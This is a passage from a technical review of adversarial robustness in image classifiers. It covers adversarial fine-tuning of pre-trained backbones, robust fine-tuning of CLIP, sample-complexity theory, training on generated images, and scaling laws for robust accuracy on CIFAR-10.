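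After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning with TRADES, a ConvNeXt-B with supervised pre-training on ImageNet-21K (also known as ImageNet-22K) ranked first overall. Its average placing was about fourth of 80, and its average accuracy was 66.0%. The best transformer, an EVA-02 model pre-trained to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet-21K images, ranked sixth.

The study's full tables contain five pairs of backbones with the same architecture and type of pre-training but different datasets. These are their average accuracies after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning:

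| Backbone | Pre-training data | TRADES | Standard loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-1K → ImageNet-21K | 54.7% → 66.0% | 48.0% → 53.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet-1K → ImageNet-21K | 52.0% → 50.2% | 47.3% → 43.7% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1K → ImageNet-21K | 41.7% → 30.7% | 37.7% → 29.1% |
| ViT-S | ImageNet-1K → ImageNet-21K | 30.5% → 27.5% | 9.1% → 21.6% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | LAION-Aesthetic → LAION-2B | 60.8% → 64.7% | 48.4% → 51.4% |

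The larger dataset gave better results in five of the ten comparisons. It helped ConvNeXt-B with both losses but made ViT-B 9 to 11 points worse. The last row has the best-matched pair, because LAION-Aesthetic is a filtered subset of the two billion captioned web pictures in LAION-2B, and both models trained on 13 billion samples in total. In that row, results were three to four points better with the larger dataset.

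Other details of pre-training can matter just as much. A version of the winning ConvNeXt-B that had an extra round of clean training on ImageNet-1K averaged 56.7%, 9 points lower. The learning-rate search adds more noise, because each combination had a fixed limit of 140 minutes, which left time to test fewer settings on slower models. The gains and losses in the table are therefore rough estimates of the effect of data.

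The study also includes no models above about 90 million parameters. This seriously limits what it can show about the effect of more data, because larger models may make better use of it. In the AdvXL experiments, ViT-H/14 clearly beat ViT-L/16 only once the dataset grew beyond ImageNet-1K. The poor result for ViT-B with ImageNet-21K may not hold for a transformer several times its size.

### Why the start matters more when less can change

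When fine-tuning is short or limited to the last layer, backbones adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet-1K take the top three places. A robust ConvNeXt-T ranks first after five epochs, and a robust DeiT-S ranks first when only the last layer changes. With long fine-tuning, the best adversarially pre-trained backbone ranks ninth.

The advantage of adversarial pre-training is smaller when models are ranked by summed accuracies. A Swin-B with clean pre-training comes second after five epochs, with 24.2% against the leader's 25.8%, and an EVA-02 with clean pre-training comes second in last-layer training, with 27.0% against 30.4%. Even the top models in these two settings are far below the 66.0% of the best long run, so adversarial pre-training does not make up for training for only five epochs or training only the last layer.

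The earlier example with two measurements shows why frozen weights are such a handicap. Ordinary training combines the measurements into the score

$$s = x_1 + 40x_2$$

If a frozen network outputs only s, a new last layer can rescale the score but cannot reduce the 40. The average of s is +5 for one class and −5 for the other. An attacker who shifts both measurements by 0.2 changes s by 8.2, enough to move a typical example well into the wrong class. Adversarial training of all the weights could lower the 40 to zero. A real network outputs hundreds of features, which the last layer can combine in more ways, but it still cannot separate what earlier layers have mixed together.

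Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, measured this effect directly. They took a ViT-B with three kinds of pre-training and trained it adversarially at 8/255, each time changing a different share of its weights. One of the methods was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

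Here B and A are thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension and α is a scaling constant. With r = 16, the correction to a 768×768 matrix has 24,576 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. Hua and colleagues applied it to the query and value matrices of every block, which comes to about 0.7% of the parameters of ViT-B. These are the accuracies under PGD-10:

| Target data | Weights that change | Clean ImageNet-1K | Clean CLIP (LAION-2B) | Adversarial ImageNet-1K |
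|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All | 50.5% | 45.3% | 51.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LoRA and last layer | 47.7% | 41.0% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bias terms and last layer | 31.2% | 32.1% | 52.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Last layer only | 0.2% | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| Caltech256 | All | 25.9% | 5.3% | 36.7% |
| Caltech256 | LoRA and last layer | 1.1% | 4.9% | 45.2% |
| Caltech256 | Bias terms and last layer | 16.1% | 5.0% | 47.2% |
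| Caltech256 | Last layer only | 0.5% | 0.5% | 48.2% |

On CIFAR-10, starting from adversarially pre-trained weights added only 1.2 points when all weights could change, but almost 36 points when only the last layer could. On Caltech256, which has 257 object classes and fewer than 15,000 training images, it added nearly 11 points even with full fine-tuning. A small dataset gives the network fewer updates and examples with which to replace its fragile features.

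Fine-tuning without attacks can also remove robustness that a network already has. Hua and colleagues fine-tuned an adversarially pre-trained Swin-B this way on Caltech256. Its accuracy under PGD was 47.1% when they trained only the last layer and 0.2% when they trained all the weights. The robustness of a fully fine-tuned model must therefore come almost entirely from the attacks in its fine-tuning, while a model with only a new last layer gets most of its robustness from pre-training.

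They used this result to improve full fine-tuning with a method called Robust Linear Initialization, which first trains only the last layer adversarially and then trains the whole network. The last layer is no longer random when the other weights start to change, so it disturbs the robust features less. Across five datasets, the method raised Swin-B's average accuracy under PGD from 40.0% to 46.3%. Most of the gain came from Stanford Dogs, where robust accuracy rose from 24.8% to 45.6%. The pictures and breeds in Stanford Dogs come from ImageNet, so the pre-trained features suited the task unusually well. On the other four datasets, the average gain was 2.6 points.

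These results do not fully agree with the larger comparison in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. There, adversarial pre-training helped DeiT-S, ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50 in last-layer training, but the robust ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B scored lower on average than their clean ImageNet-1K versions. Hua and colleagues found that a robust ViT-B did much better on both of their datasets. The two studies used different robust checkpoints and tests, and poor tuning may have held back some of the larger models. There is a strong theoretical reason to expect an advantage, so the lower scores of the two Base-size models are more surprising than the gains.

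Better methods might get more robustness out of a small number of trainable weights. Lv, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper adversarial tuning for boosting adversarial robustness of pretrained large vision transformers*, observe that adversarial training with LoRA struggles to match full fine-tuning. They treat each of several adversarial training methods as a separate task and use a second network, a hypernetwork, to generate the LoRA correction for each. They pick methods at random during training so that what the hypernetwork learns from one can help with the others, then merge the corrections into one. They report higher robustness than earlier methods without excessive extra compute. An earlier version, *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (2024), tested the approach on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, which are all close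 to ImageNet, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on aircraft or cars.

### Raising the attack strength gradually

Full fine-tuning from clean weights can also fail because the attacks are too strong at the start. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) trained six clean backbones on five small datasets for 50 epochs. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the new task rose from the first epoch. With attacks at 4/255, it began to rise only around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on Stanford Cars, and after epoch 30 on Aircraft, a set of 100 aircraft variants. Longer delays were associated with lower final accuracy, with a correlation above 90%.

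They suggest that the attacks distort the features the network needs for the new task before it has learned to use them. The gradients of the clean and adversarial losses can also point in opposite directions. In one of their runs, ordinary fine-tuning steadily lowered the clean loss while the adversarial loss rose.

Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, starts with ordinary fine-tuning and then raises the radius in a straight line to its target ε_g:

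$$\varepsilon(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\ \varepsilon_g\,\dfrac{t - T_1}{T_2 - T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\ \varepsilon_g & t \ge T_2 \end{cases}$$

Here t is the epoch, T₁ is 12 and T₂ is 37. With a target of 4/255, the radius reaches about 2/255 halfway through the run. The warm-up used by Debenedetti and colleagues is the special case with T₁ = 0.

These are the averages over the five datasets at 4/255, measured with ten steps of AutoAttack's APGD:

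| Backbone | Clean pre-training data | Clean accuracy, fixed → scheduled | Robust accuracy, fixed → scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 37.3% → 67.8% | 17.0% → 20.1% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1K | 37.3% → 71.0% | 16.9% → 22.7% |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 56.4% → 79.8% | 32.1% → 39.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 61.1% → 84.1% | 37.6% → 45.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B | LAION-2B | 12.7% → 73.8% | 5.7% → 39.1% |
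| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | LAION-2B | 24.1% → 80.7% | 14.4% → 49.1% |

The schedule reverses the apparent effect of pre-training on more data. The CLIP ViT-B was 11 points less robust than the ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-1K when the radius was fixed, but 16 points more robust with the schedule. Hua and colleagues had concluded from fixed-radius training that a larger clean dataset does not help, but their CLIP model may just have needed a smaller radius at the start of training.

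CLIP also differs from the other ViT-B in learning from captions instead of labels, so the 16 points can't be attributed to data alone. Still, the reversal weakens any claim that large clean datasets are useless for adversarial fine-tuning. The same problem could affect the ViT-B results in the comparison of 40 backbones, which also used a fixed 4/255 in training.

Ngnawé and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay for fixed-radius training and then reused them for the schedule, so the gain does not come from favourable tuning. It does not seem to come from a weak attack either, since the Swin-B trained with the schedule kept 42.0% accuracy on Stanford Cars under AutoAttack, close to its 43.2% under APGD.

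The attack radius has to increase gradually. When Swin-B trained on Stanford Cars with no attacks for 12 epochs and then switched straight to the full radius, its clean accuracy fell to 1.9%. A linear increase from the first epoch to epoch 12 worked better than a fixed radius, and longer increases generally gave higher clean accuracy. The default schedule is a compromise between clean and robust accuracy. Increasing the radius between epochs 5 and 25 raised robust accuracy from 43.2% to 48.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.7% to 81.1%.

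The schedule reduced robust accuracy at 4/255 in 9 of the 30 combinations of backbone and dataset. All nine involved backbones pre-trained on ImageNet, and four were on Stanford Dogs. When a network has already learned the classes in pre-training, it gains little from a clean adaptation phase and trains for fewer epochs at full attack strength. The Imagenette results also fit this explanation. Swin-B reached 85.1% robust accuracy there with a fixed radius and 85.5% with the schedule, compared with 4.8% and 32.0% on Aircraft, so testing only on Imagenette would hide the problem almost entirely.

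Ngnawé and colleagues also report the average accuracy over all radii from zero to the target, which they call expected robustness:

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g} \mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

The schedule improved this measure in all 60 comparisons at 4/255 and 8/255. Much of the improvement comes from higher accuracy at small radii, so it matters less if every attacker uses the full radius.

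Adversarially pre-trained backbones need the schedule less, and it can make them less robust. On Aircraft, the schedule lowered the accuracy of an adversarially pre-trained Swin-B at 4/255 from 56.5% to 49.9%. The experiments of Hua and colleagues would lead us to expect this drop, because the schedule begins with 12 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, which can erase the robustness gained in pre-training.

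A clean start with the schedule can still compete with an adversarial one. These are the robust accuracies of three versions of ConvNeXt-B at 4/255, each with the better-suited method:

| Starting weights | Radius | Aircraft | Caltech256 | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, ImageNet-21K, then 1K | Scheduled | 38.0% | 61.5% | 57.7% |
| Clean, CLIP on LAION-2B | Scheduled | 50.7% | 52.7% | 74.1% |
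| Adversarial, ImageNet-1K | Fixed | 62.0% | 67.1% | 68.4% |

The adversarial start was best on Aircraft and Caltech256, but CLIP was best on Stanford Cars by 5.7 points. With 1,000 test pictures, the 95% confidence interval for that lead is about 2 to 10 points. The web captions CLIP trained on probably name many car models, while ImageNet has only broad types such as "sports car". Clean pre-training on data that covers the target task well can therefore help more than adversarial pre-training on less relevant pictures.

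### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

Adversarially fine-tuning CLIP on one dataset could also make it lose what it learned from captioned images, which would reduce its zero-shot accuracy on all other datasets. The two standard methods, TeCoA and FARE, both attack the images and change only the image encoder, but they use different training targets.

TeCoA uses the label. Let φ(x + δ) be the encoder's vector for an attacked picture, v_k the text vector for class k, and y the correct class. The loss is

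$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,v_y)/t}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,v_k)/t}}$$

where t is a constant. The loss is small when the attacked picture's vector is closer to the correct class name than to the other names in the list. TeCoA therefore preserves the distinctions between the fine-tuning classes. Two models of car with the same ImageNet label could end up with almost identical vectors without raising the loss.

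FARE uses no labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ₀, and trains the new encoder to give an attacked picture the same vector that the original gave the clean one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The attack looks for the δ that makes this distance largest. Since δ = 0 is one of the attacker's options, a small worst-case loss also means that the vectors of clean pictures have hardly changed. If the worst-case distance is at most η, then a linear classifier with weights w gives scores that satisfy

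$$|w\cdot\phi(x+\delta) - w\cdot\phi_0(x)| \le \|w\|_2\,\eta$$

So the scores stay close to the original CLIP's for any class names, including those outside ImageNet. For the same reason, a chatbot built on the original CLIP can use the new encoder without retraining.

The results match these aims. *Robust CLIP* (2024), which introduced FARE, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with each method and tested the models there and on 13 other datasets. TeCoA was better on ImageNet, with and without attacks. On the other datasets, TeCoA lost much of CLIP's clean accuracy, while FARE kept considerably more of it.

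In the ΔCLIP comparison, TeCoA was about 7 points more robust than FARE on ImageNet-1K, but it lowered CLIP's clean accuracy on Stanford Cars by 40 points, while FARE lowered it by 14. FARE was also more robust on Stanford Cars, because a model cannot be robust on images it no longer classifies correctly.

FARE may be less robust than TeCoA on ImageNet because its target is harder to match. FARE trains the encoder to reproduce the whole original CLIP vector from an attacked picture, including its fragile details. An encoder trained with TeCoA can drop any detail that does not help predict the labels.

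The choice of fine-tuning data does not seem to explain the difference in clean accuracy. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods after fine-tuning on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. FARE still has the higher clean accuracy in 10 of 11 results, by as much as 23 points.

The attack used in training also affects the trade-off. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that TeCoA usually trains with a two-step attack at 1/255, and FARE with a ten-step attack at 2/255. Comparing the methods at these settings would mix the effect of the loss with the effect of a stronger attack. *Robust CLIP* avoids this by training models with both methods at 2/255 and again at 4/255.

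Both methods also give some robustness on datasets not used in fine-tuning. According to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), TeCoA's robustness carries over to other classification tasks without further training. Clean pre-training makes this possible because the fine-tuned encoder still relies on the link between pictures and class names learned there. A later method, PMG-AFT, uses the original CLIP as a guide in two terms added to TeCoA's loss. These terms are meant to improve accuracy on both clean and attacked pictures from other datasets.

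Other methods lose a little clean accuracy but gain much more robustness. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports average clean accuracy 3.41 points lower than FARE's, but robust accuracy 23.84 points higher.

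## How much data, model size and compute each contribute

The AdvXL runs and the comparisons of pre-trained backbones mostly changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of a gain came from data. On CIFAR-10, researchers can vary the amount of data without changing the rest of the training, because image generators can supply tens of millions of extra pictures of its ten classes. Most of these experiments use CNNs, and the effect of more images is still hard to separate from the effect of longer training.

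### Why robustness can take more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a robust classifier can need far more training examples than an ordinary one. Their main model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each example is a list of d numbers:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta,\; \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$$

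The examples of one class scatter around θ and those of the other around −θ, with noise of standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates. If σ is at most a small constant times d^{1/4}, a single labelled example (x, y) is enough to give a linear classifier with weights yx 99% clean accuracy.

For robustness at radius ε, the theorem gives two bounds on the number of examples n:

$$n \ge c_1\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d} \;\;\text{(enough)}, \qquad n \le c_2\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\;\text{(too few)}$$

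The first sample size guarantees 99% robust accuracy when ε lies between ¼d^{−1/4} and ¼, and the average of the values yx is enough as the classifier. Below the second sample size, with σ at a constant times d^{1/4} and θ drawn at random, no learning algorithm does appreciably better than guessing under attack. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed therefore grows roughly with √d. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of values, so a classifier needs about twice as many examples.

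Suppose d is 150,528, the number of values in a 224×224 colour picture, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, σ = 12 and ε = 0.25. A direct calculation shows that a classifier built from one example has 99.6% accuracy on clean data and about 0.01% under attack. Accuracy under attack rises to about 13% with four examples and about 99% with twelve.

Each weight learned from one example is ±1 plus noise of size 12. On a clean picture, the noise in the 150,528 weights mostly cancels out, but an attacker can make it add up, as in the earlier linear model. Averaging twelve examples shrinks the noise to about 3.5 per weight. The lower bound is too weak to rule out a better method that needs only one example here, so it is more useful for showing how the number of examples needed grows with d than for giving exact numbers.

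The number of extra examples needed also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every value is exactly +1 or −1, as in a black-and-white drawing. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar thresholding layer reduced the number of examples needed on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are almost black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

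### What the theorem leaves open about clean pre-training

The theorem's lower bound implies that a model trained on too few examples cannot be robust, but not that a large enough clean dataset will make it robust.

The upper bound produces a robust classifier without any attacks in training only because the noise is the same in every direction, which makes a standard linear classifier also the most robust one. In the earlier example with two measurements, the noise was unequal, and ordinary training produced a classifier that relied on the fragile measurement however much data it had. Photographs seem to be more like that example. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) tested a ViT-B/16 with clean pre-training on ImageNet-21K and ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 97.88% on clean images and close to zero under most attacks.

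The theorem also assumes that all examples come from the target task, whereas pre-training images usually come from elsewhere. However, Schmidt and colleagues point out that an algorithm with prior information about θ could get around the lower bound, and pre-training is one way to supply that information. This would fit the finding that adversarial fine-tuning works better when it starts from clean weights than from random ones.

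Adding training data can lower an adversarially trained model's accuracy on clean test data in some settings, according to *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020).

### Generated images as training data

The extra examples do not need human labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as TRADES does. The stability part requires no labels, so unlabelled images can reduce it.

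Diffusion models can generate an almost unlimited number of training pictures. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture in a series of small steps. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model called EDM, trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. EDM takes a class name as input, so every picture it generates has a label. For their set of one million pictures, they generated five million and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest.

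Their training schedule makes the comparison unusually clean. An epoch always contains 50,000 pictures, for example 15,000 originals and 35,000 generated ones, however large the generated set is. They could therefore add images without adding training steps. The table collects their tests of one factor at a time, under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| What changed | What stayed fixed | Change | Robust accuracy |
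|---|---|---|---|
| Number of generated images | WideResNet-28-10, 400 epochs | None → 1 million | 54.37% → 63.35% |
| Number of generated images | WideResNet-28-10, 400 epochs | 1 million → 50 million | 63.35% → 64.53% |
| Training length | WideResNet-28-10, 20 million images | 400 → 2,400 epochs | 63.69% → 67.31% |
| Model size | 1 million images, 400 epochs | 36 → 267 million parameters | 63.35% → 65.54% |
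| Image quality (FID) | WideResNet-28-10, 1 million images, 400 epochs | 35.5 → 1.8 | 57.78% → 63.35% |

FID measures how much the generated pictures as a group differ from real ones, and lower is better. Five runs of the 63.35% model varied by about 0.12 points, so all of these differences are much larger than the usual variation between runs.

The first million generated images added nine points, and the next 49 million added just over one. This could understate the value of the larger sets, because they were unfiltered and training didn't use all of the largest one. A 400-epoch run draws only about 14 million generated images in total, far fewer than 50 million.

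Longer training helped only when there were enough images. Without generated data, the network peaked at 54.57% around epoch 86 of 400 and had fallen to 44.89% by the end. With 20 million generated images, it kept improving up to about 1,600 epochs. Much of the benefit of extra data therefore comes from letting the network train longer without overfitting.

Even poor images help. Training with images generated in only five steps, with an FID of 35.5, gave 3.4 points more than training without generated images.

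The generator's training data may matter as much as its image quality. For TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, Wang, Pang and colleagues made one million images with a generator trained only on TinyImageNet and another million with one trained on ImageNet. The classifier reached 23.40% with the first set and 31.30% with the second, although the share of original pictures in each batch also differed. An earlier model trained without generated images reached 21.56%. Generated images can therefore carry information from a larger set of real photographs.

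### A vision transformer on 32×32 pictures

CNNs had long ranked highest for robustness on CIFAR-10, and in the tests by Mo and colleagues they beat Swin transformers by five to six points. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, suspected that the transformers had seen too few images. They trained ViT-B/2, which splits a 32×32 image into 256 patches of 2×2 pixels, on the 50 million images from Wang, Pang and colleagues. They used ten-step TRADES for 2,000 epochs and describe no pre-training on other images.

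| Model | Parameters | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

With the same generated images and number of epochs, ViT-B/2 matched the WideResNet while using a third of the parameters and 56% of the computation per picture. Its lead of 0.6 points is too small to be conclusive on 10,000 test pictures. Wu and colleagues also used the TRADES weight that scored best on the test set, which slightly favours their model. ViT-L/2's lead of 1.5 points at 2,000 epochs is more convincing, but its training speed suggests that it needs about three times as much computation per step as ViT-B/2, which would be well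 above what the WideResNet needs.

These scores depended on the generated images. In shorter runs of 1,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 reached 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD when trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and 73.77% when 90% of the training images were generated. Its clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to 94.40%.

The optimizer also mattered. The main runs used Lion, a newer optimizer; with SGD, ViT-B/2 stalled at 75.06% clean accuracy. Switching a WideResNet-28-10 to Lion changed its robust accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the optimizer does not explain the transformer's strength relative to CNNs.

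These results are strong evidence against the belief that transformers are unsuited to small images. Their earlier weakness seems to have come from too little data and unsuitable training. Patch size may also have contributed, since Shao and colleagues used 64 patches per image and Wu and colleagues used 256, but no experiment here varies patch size alone. The success also required a lot of compute. At the reported speeds, the 10,000-epoch run took about 43 hours on a large cluster of TPU chips.

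### A scaling law for adversarial training

Deciding how to use a larger compute budget takes more than single comparisons. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and fitted a curve to the best accuracy at each level of compute. Accuracy grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.01, so ten times the compute would raise 60% to about 61.4%. They varied model size, attack steps and epochs, but used either no generated images or one million, so limited data may explain part of the slow growth.

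Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, let the data grow as well. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. With their fitted constants, the loss on attacked test pictures is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

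Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and F is their FID. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow. The last term is a floor that only better images can lower. A second fit converts loss to robust accuracy, as 1.2575 − 0.7496L. Putting numbers into the two formulas shows what each factor is worth to a network with 100 million parameters, 100 million images and an FID of 1.65, the best of their generators:

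| Change | Predicted accuracy under 40-step PGD | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 1× |
| Ten times the parameters | 72.1% | 10× |
| Ten times the images | 72.9% | 10× |
| Ten times both | 75.4% | 100× |
| Perfect images (FID of 0), same number | 73.0% | 1× |

Perfect images would be worth slightly more than ten times as many of the current ones.

As compute increases, the scaling law implies that the model and the dataset should grow at nearly the same rate. With 100 times the compute, the best model is about 9.5 times as large and trains on about 10.5 times as many images. When the images are of poor quality, more of the compute should go to a larger model, because extra images help less.

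Bartoldson and colleagues tested this advice by training a network with 79 million parameters on more images, using the same amount of compute as WideResNet-70-16. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points above the larger model, though some of its images also came from better generators. Their best network, the 73.71% model that leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million samples.

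The law does not separate the effect of more images from the effect of longer training. In the runs behind it, the network sees almost every image only once, so D counts both distinct images and training steps. Wang, Pang and colleagues found that 50 times as many images added only 1.2 points when the number of steps stayed the same. The 3.4 points that the law predicts for ten times as many images therefore include the benefit of training ten times as long.

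### The predicted limit near 90%

Even with an infinitely large model and unlimited perfect images, the floor of 0.48 remains, which limits robust accuracy to about 90%. For images with an FID of 1.65, the same formulas give a limit of about 84%. Progress towards these limits is very slow. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

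They then tested whether the missing 10% was a failure of the networks. AutoAttack had fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures, and three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label these. The team classified 727 of them as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Average human accuracy was 90.46%, assuming people would label the other 7,371 pictures correctly.

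A score of 100% at 8/255 would sometimes require a model to give a label that people no longer see in the picture. Excluding these invalid pictures raises the best model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so most of its errors are real.

The close match between the law's 90% and the human 90% is not conclusive, because the law extrapolates far beyond any network trained so far, and the human estimate comes from three colleagues looking at attacks designed for one network. Attacks designed for a different network would produce different pictures. The share of invalid pictures may also differ at 4/255 on ImageNet, where the pictures are much larger and the changes smaller.

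### Does the law fit transformers?

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted only WideResNets and named ViTs on ImageNet as a test for later work. The models of Wu and colleagues allow a rough check on CIFAR-10. The predictions below come from the published constants, minus one point because AutoAttack is usually about that much harder than 40-step PGD. Samples are the number of epochs times 50,000:

| Model | Parameters | Samples | Predicted | Measured |
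|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 120 million | 66.9% | 67.3% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 100 million | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 500 million | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 100 million | 68.0% | 71.3% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 100 million | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 500 million | 72.1% | 75.0% |

The WideResNets beat their predictions by about one point or less, and the transformers by about three. Rounding in the published constants could shift the predictions by a point or so, but it would shift all six in the same direction. Parameter counts are also not quite comparable, because ViT-B/2 does more computation per parameter, but correcting for that would explain less than one point of its surplus over the prediction.

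The gain from longer training does fit the law, which predicts that training ViT-L/2 on five times as many samples would add 2.5 points; it added 2.8. The law may therefore have the right form for transformers but constants that are too pessimistic. However, three transformer runs are far too few to fit new exponents, and they reused the same 50 million images several times, while the law assumes mostly fresh images.

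Adversarial training can also be improved in ways other than scaling data, model size or compute. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses diffusion models to generate images and also trains classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal features. Matching these features consistently improved adversarial training across the paper's settings and datasets, so a diffusion model can contribute through its features as well as its images.

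### Which effects remain mixed

Researchers have directly tested how the number of images, image quality and training length each affect WideResNets on CIFAR-10. They have not fully separated the effect of model size from that of compute, because a larger network uses more compute per image. If both networks get the same total compute, the larger one trains for fewer steps, so training length changes along with model size.

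There is less evidence for transformers. Wu and colleagues varied model size and training length separately, but every run with generated images used the same 50 million. So they did not test whether a ViT needs 50 million distinct images or would do as well with one million and the same number of training steps.

On ImageNet, AdvXL reports a gain of 1.4 points from a larger dataset when the number of samples is held equal, based on a single pair of runs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* uses a statistical fit to separate the effect of data from that of model size, and only for attacks that do not adapt to the model. A clearer test on ImageNet would follow the CIFAR-10 design, adversarially training ViTs of two sizes on nested subsets of a large photo collection for the same number of steps.
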